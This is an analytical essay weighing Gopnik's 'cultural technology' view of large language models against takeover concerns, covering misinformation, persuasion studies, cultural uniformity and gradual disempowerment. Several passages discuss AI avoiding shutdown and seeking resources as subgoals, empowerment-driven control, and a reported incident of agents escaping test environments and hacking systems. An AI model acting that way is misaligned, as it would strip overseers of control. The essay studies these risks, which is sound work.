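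Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made a similar point about machines when he said that AI would not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Russell replied in 2019 that nobody needs to build one in, because a machine will avoid being switched off as a subgoal of almost any objective people give it. It only has to work out that it can't fetch the coffee, or do whatever else it is for, once it is off. By the same reasoning, it will seek resources, since more of them help with nearly every task.

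Russell adds what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had objected that a program clever enough to subvert human society would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program might well understand this and still not count it as a problem, if its objective did not include avoiding such trouble.

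Orthogonality means that even if more intelligent animals cooperate more, more intelligent machines may not. It doesn't show that dangerous goals are likely, since a highly intelligent machine could also have very modest ones. The argument about subgoals gives a reason to expect power-seeking, even from machines with modest goals.

Suppose a machine's only goal is to keep a room at 20°C, which is homeostasis in its simplest form. Each heater fails with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and one working heater is enough. One heater gives a 90% chance of success, two give 99%, three 99.9% and four 99.99%. If adding heaters has no drawback, the machine always does better with one more. If each heater has a drawback equivalent to losing 0.5 percentage points of success, the machine will stop at three, because the fourth adds only 0.09 points. So the goal of keeping things stable does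 not by itself stop a machine from accumulating resources, and this machine stops only because of the drawback of adding heaters.

The brine shrimp's moderation may reflect its circumstances more than the nature of intelligent systems. Looking for food uses energy and exposes it to predators, and it could not store all the krill in the ocean anyway. Humans cooperate more than almost any other animal, yet they have taken over a large part of the planet and, as Russell mentions, wiped out other species, so a group whose members cooperate can still be disastrous for those outside it.

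Evidence about animals may not apply to trained AI systems. Gopnik's explanation of why intelligent animals cooperate depends on childhood and care, and a language model has neither in the relevant sense. Russell's argument does not automatically apply either, because it assumes a machine that pursues a fixed objective, and a model trained on human text and ratings may have no single objective of that kind. If Gopnik is right that such models reproduce human patterns, they should reproduce human ambition as well as restraint. Training that rewards an agent for finishing long tasks probably makes it more like the machine Russell describes.

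Gopnik's own research raises a further difficulty. She told Eagleman that her group was asking what would happen if a reinforcement learning system tried to gain information or become more effective, instead of trying to get a high score. Researchers call one version of this goal "empowerment", which is roughly how much an agent's choice of action determines what happens next. An agent with four actions that reliably produce four different outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions all lead to the same outcome has none. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), from Gopnik's group, reports that children and adults are sensitive to controllability when they experiment. A machine that learned by seeking empowerment would have a built-in motive to control its surroundings. That is very different from wanting to rule people, but people are part of those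 surroundings, so a designer would have to make sure the machine treated them differently from everything else.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December. This shows that agents can act effectively outside the limits their developers intended, which is hard to reconcile with thinking of them only as libraries, but it doesn't show that they want power. An agent might leave a test environment because its task seemed to require it, which would be a small-scale example of Russell's subgoal, or because it misjudged where the limits were. Better evidence of power-seeking would be agents that kept their access after the task was over, collected more than the task needed, or resisted when people tried to stop them.

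### Agents that are possible in principle

Farrell and colleagues concede that artificial agents are possible in principle and that people can debate how much to worry about them now, but they regard this as a separate question from what large models are doing at present. Gopnik told Eagleman much the same. She said that treating a large model as an agent is a "category mistake", and that building a real agent is much harder and much further away. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* repeated in May 2026 that it is an error to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

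Conceding that artificial agents are possible narrows the argument a good deal, because takeover is then a coherent idea, unlike a library seizing power. The remaining claim is that concerns about takeover do not apply to large models, which depends on what counts as a large model. Even if scaling alone never turns a large model into an agent, developers may make it one by other means. They already put large models inside programs that give them tools, memory and a task, and train the models on the results. A system that consults a library catalogue, acts on what it finds and checks what happened begins to look like an agent, even though the catalogue alone is not one.

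About a year passed between Gopnik's first test and a result that arguably meets it. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the *Science* paper's judgement that artificial systems were still very far from human capacities, although the second test may well take much longer to meet.

Even if dangerous agents are far off, that alone would not settle when to start preparing, either. Russell compares the problem to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. Someone who thought that dangerous agents were thirty years away, and that making them safe would take ten, could reasonably leave the work for later. Gopnik has given a view on how far away such agents are, but the case for waiting also depends on how long it would take to make them safe.

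## The dangers Gopnik puts first

The dangers that worry Gopnik most come from large models that companies already sell, so they do not depend on when, or whether, anyone builds a dangerous agent. They resemble the troubles that followed earlier cultural technologies. Gopnik's fourth claim, that takeover stories distract from these dangers, would matter little if they were minor, so it helps to look first at how each one works.

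### Misinformation

Farrell and colleagues say that language models produce falsehoods because they choose probable words without comparing them with the world. These fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations, are therefore hard to get rid of. In *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell goes further and says that everything a language model produces is a hallucination, though some hallucinations happen to be true.

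Gopnik uses early print as a precedent. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *A Room Where Science Meets Story*, she described pamphlets full of rumour and "libelous pornography", some of it about Marie Antoinette. Societies only gradually developed newspapers, editors and libel law. She also mentioned Socrates, who distrusted writing because readers would believe whatever was written down and could not question a book.

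People can question a chatbot, which ought to meet Socrates' complaint, but conversation also makes a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

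Telling models to supply facts and evidence was the most persuasive instruction, but it made their claims less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under others. In the most persuasive conditions, models made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9. The falsehoods look like a by-product of making so many claims. They did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up increased its inaccurate claims without making it more persuasive.

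These results support Gopnik's worry but complicate the explanation. Accuracy depended a good deal on what people had trained and told the models to do. For example, training open models to copy successful conversations made their claims 4.89 percentage points more accurate but didn't make the models reliably more persuasive. So developers have some control over how accurate a model's claims are, even if the model has no conception of truth. It is also unclear how many people would spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

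### Producers and distributors

Writers and publishers need each other, but their interests conflict. Distributors profit from getting information cheaply, while producers profit from getting it distributed cheaply. Farrell and colleagues think large models make this old conflict worse, because the models process nearly all the available information at once and a few companies own them. Those companies may be able to keep most of the gains at everyone else's expense.

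Each producer contributes very little, which is part of the problem. Suppose a model earns its owner $100 million a year from the work of a million writers. If one writer withdrew, the model would barely get worse, and its revenue might fall by $10. The owner has no reason to offer any single writer more than $10, so paying all of them at that rate would cost only $10 million. If all the writers withdrew together, the owner would lose $100 million. The villagers in Gopnik's stone soup story are in the same position, because leaving out any one carrot would barely change the taste of the soup.

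Persuasion fits this picture less well. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that powerful actors could gain from having the best training methods to themselves. But they also took a small open model and had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. Reducing the power of the big companies would not prevent people from misusing small models in this way, and a regulator might find a few large owners easier to supervise than thousands of small ones.

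### Cultural uniformity

Large models are more accurate about what is common in their training data than about what is rare or new. Farrell and colleagues suspect that this could make culture more uniform, as the sociologist Max Weber feared that markets and bureaucracies would. They also mention John Stuart Mill's opposite hope, that trade would acquaint people with other ways of life.

A model that reproduced its data faithfully would not narrow anything by itself. But suppose 60% of people who write about time compare it to a river and 40% to a thief, and a model squares those odds, from 3:2 to 9:4. It would choose the river 69% of the time. If people then wrote as the model did, and the next model learned from them and squared the odds again, the river's share would rise to 84%, and after another round to 96%.

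In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each one from every model. They scored the similarity of pairs of answers on a scale where randomly paired answers get 0.1 to 0.2 and identical ones get 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models asked for a motto about success and wealth both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

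Randomly paired answers are a weak comparison, because any two answers to the same question will share a subject and many words. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. They sorted the ideas once with a language model and once with a statistical clustering method. The first row of the table comes from the original study, using a setting meant to increase variety.

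| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 81% | 61.2% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |

Much of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers used a river. But time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for it. The models may be exaggerating a human habit or just copying it, and telling which would require a matching set of human answers. The researchers tried to collect a small set, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. That failed attempt may be better evidence for Gopnik's worry than the similarity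 scores are.

Research may be narrowing too. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao, Xu and colleagues, including James Evans, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, compared natural science papers that used AI with those that did not, in a collection of 41.3 million. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less. Most of this AI was older than language models, and the figures are associations, which don't establish that AI caused the differences. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards topics with plenty of data. If so, individual scientists have a reason to keep using AI even though it narrows their field.

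The larger fear is that culture would stall if people used models to imitate and nobody innovated. Farrell and colleagues point out that cultural technologies would be useless without people who form new beliefs and values to pass on. The mathematical results of 2026 make a complete stall less likely, since models can now produce some innovations themselves, at least where a program can check the answer, which no program can do for a new style of music or a new political idea.

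### What Gopnik would do about them

Gopnik thinks AI needs regulation, and that it has to come through legislatures. She told the John Templeton Foundation's reporter that even someone opening a hot-dog stand has to go through all sorts of regulations. She also wants creators to receive a share of the income from models trained on their work, and legal responsibility for misinformation along the lines of libel law. She compares AI now to electricity in 1880, when putting it into everybody's houses would have sounded terribly dangerous. It was dangerous, she says, and it works only because of an elaborate system of regulation.

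Farrell and colleagues add that such institutions do not appear by themselves. People had to fight for deposit insurance and election law, and both worked unevenly and needed constant revision.

These remedies suit some of the dangers better than others. Payment would help with the bargaining problem if a law or a collective body set the terms for all the writers at once. Liability works best when a particular falsehood injures a particular person. Marie Antoinette might have had grounds to sue, but a voter who has heard 22 claims, most of them accurate, has no obvious injury to sue over. Neither remedy does much about uniformity, because comparing time to a river breaks no rule. Farrell and colleagues suggest building groups of models with different perspectives that debate one another. An easier measure is to reword the request. In Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, the strongest rewordings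 cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, though the number of different ideas did not clearly rise.

### Caregiving as a model for alignment

For the longer term, Gopnik suggests that caregiving could be a model for aligning AI. Parents cannot write down the right goals in advance, so they try to raise children who will form sensible goals of their own. Gopnik prefers this to the usual picture, in which AI systems become either people's slaves or their masters.

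The comparison helps with one part of the alignment problem. A machine with a fixed objective may keep pursuing it after circumstances make it harmful, whereas a system that had learned to revise its goals sensibly might stop. But children are born with feelings that care can build on, such as attachment to the people who look after them, and a trained model may have nothing comparable. Mistakes in raising a child also have more limited effects, because the child is one person among billions with similar abilities, but a company can copy a badly trained system as often as it likes.

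Caregiving also ends with parents handing control to their children. People accept that the next generation will run things, partly because it includes their own children, and many would not accept the same from machines. Caregiving is therefore a better model for a good handover than for keeping humans in charge. The comparison also applies only to systems that have goals to shape, and on Gopnik's account large models have none.

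### Whether takeover stories distract

Farrell and colleagues write that the story of superintelligent agents "actively distracts" from real problems, and Gopnik calls the golem story "a distraction from the real worries". In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) says more bluntly that fearing language models will grow into uncontrollable general intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

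Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such stories distract the public. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK, some participants read five news headlines about existential risks from AI, others read headlines about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, or how likely and serious those outcomes would be.

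The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fits the distraction charge but just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

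The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this study as showing that the distraction claim is simply not true. That goes too far, because the study is good evidence only about the public's worries, and only in the few minutes after reading some headlines. A person can rate two dangers highly at once, but a legislature has limited time, and a month spent on one bill can't be spent on another. The House of Lords' warning against distraction by apocalyptic fears, reported in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, was about policymakers. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

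Farrell and colleagues assert that existential risk distracts legislators from other dangers, but they don't measure the effect. Testing the claim would require finding out what legislators neglected when they took up existential risk. Fear of catastrophe could even have the opposite effect, if it is what gets AI onto a legislature's agenda at all. A rule like the one for hot-dog stands, requiring a company to get approval before it opens for business, could serve both people worried about misinformation and people worried about takeover.

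### Losing control without a takeover

The charge also assumes that the two sets of dangers are separate. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues go further and describe how people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power.

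They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, who can spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do. Print and other earlier technologies didn't end this dependence. If AI could do nearly every job better or more cheaply, firms and governments that kept people in those jobs would lose out to competitors that did not. States that live on oil revenue are a partial example, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less need to listen to them.

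If one institution failed, another might not be able to make up for it. If workers lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and support everyone, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the worst case, they could not afford land, energy or food and would have no way to change that. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe because it would be global and permanent, and they think it could plausibly end in human extinction.

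Gopnik could accept much of this picture, which does not involve a golem. Its dangers are economic power, cultural change and unresponsive government, all of which Farrell and colleagues want people to study. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell compares language models with markets and bureaucracies, which he describes as vast systems that cannot care whether they crush the powerless. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that making individual AI systems do what their designers want would not be enough. This gives the charge of distraction some force within AI safety research, because someone who prepares only for a sudden takeover could miss a slow loss of control.

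The existential conclusion also depends on the premise that AI will be able to replace people in almost every role. Gopnik's account of large models implies that they can't. If models depend on people for innovation, their owners will still need those people, who will keep some bargaining power. People would lose that protection if models learned to innovate, even if the models had no desires of their own. Gopnik's claim about imitation therefore matters more here than her claim about power-seeking.

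Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show people sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and include only the kinds of feedback that make things worse. He expects people to organise and resist, as they did when they won the institutions that Farrell and colleagues list. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. Both could be right at different times, because a strike is powerful while the employer needs the strikers. The laws Gopnik wants would therefore probably be much easier to win before AI has replaced most workers than afterwards.
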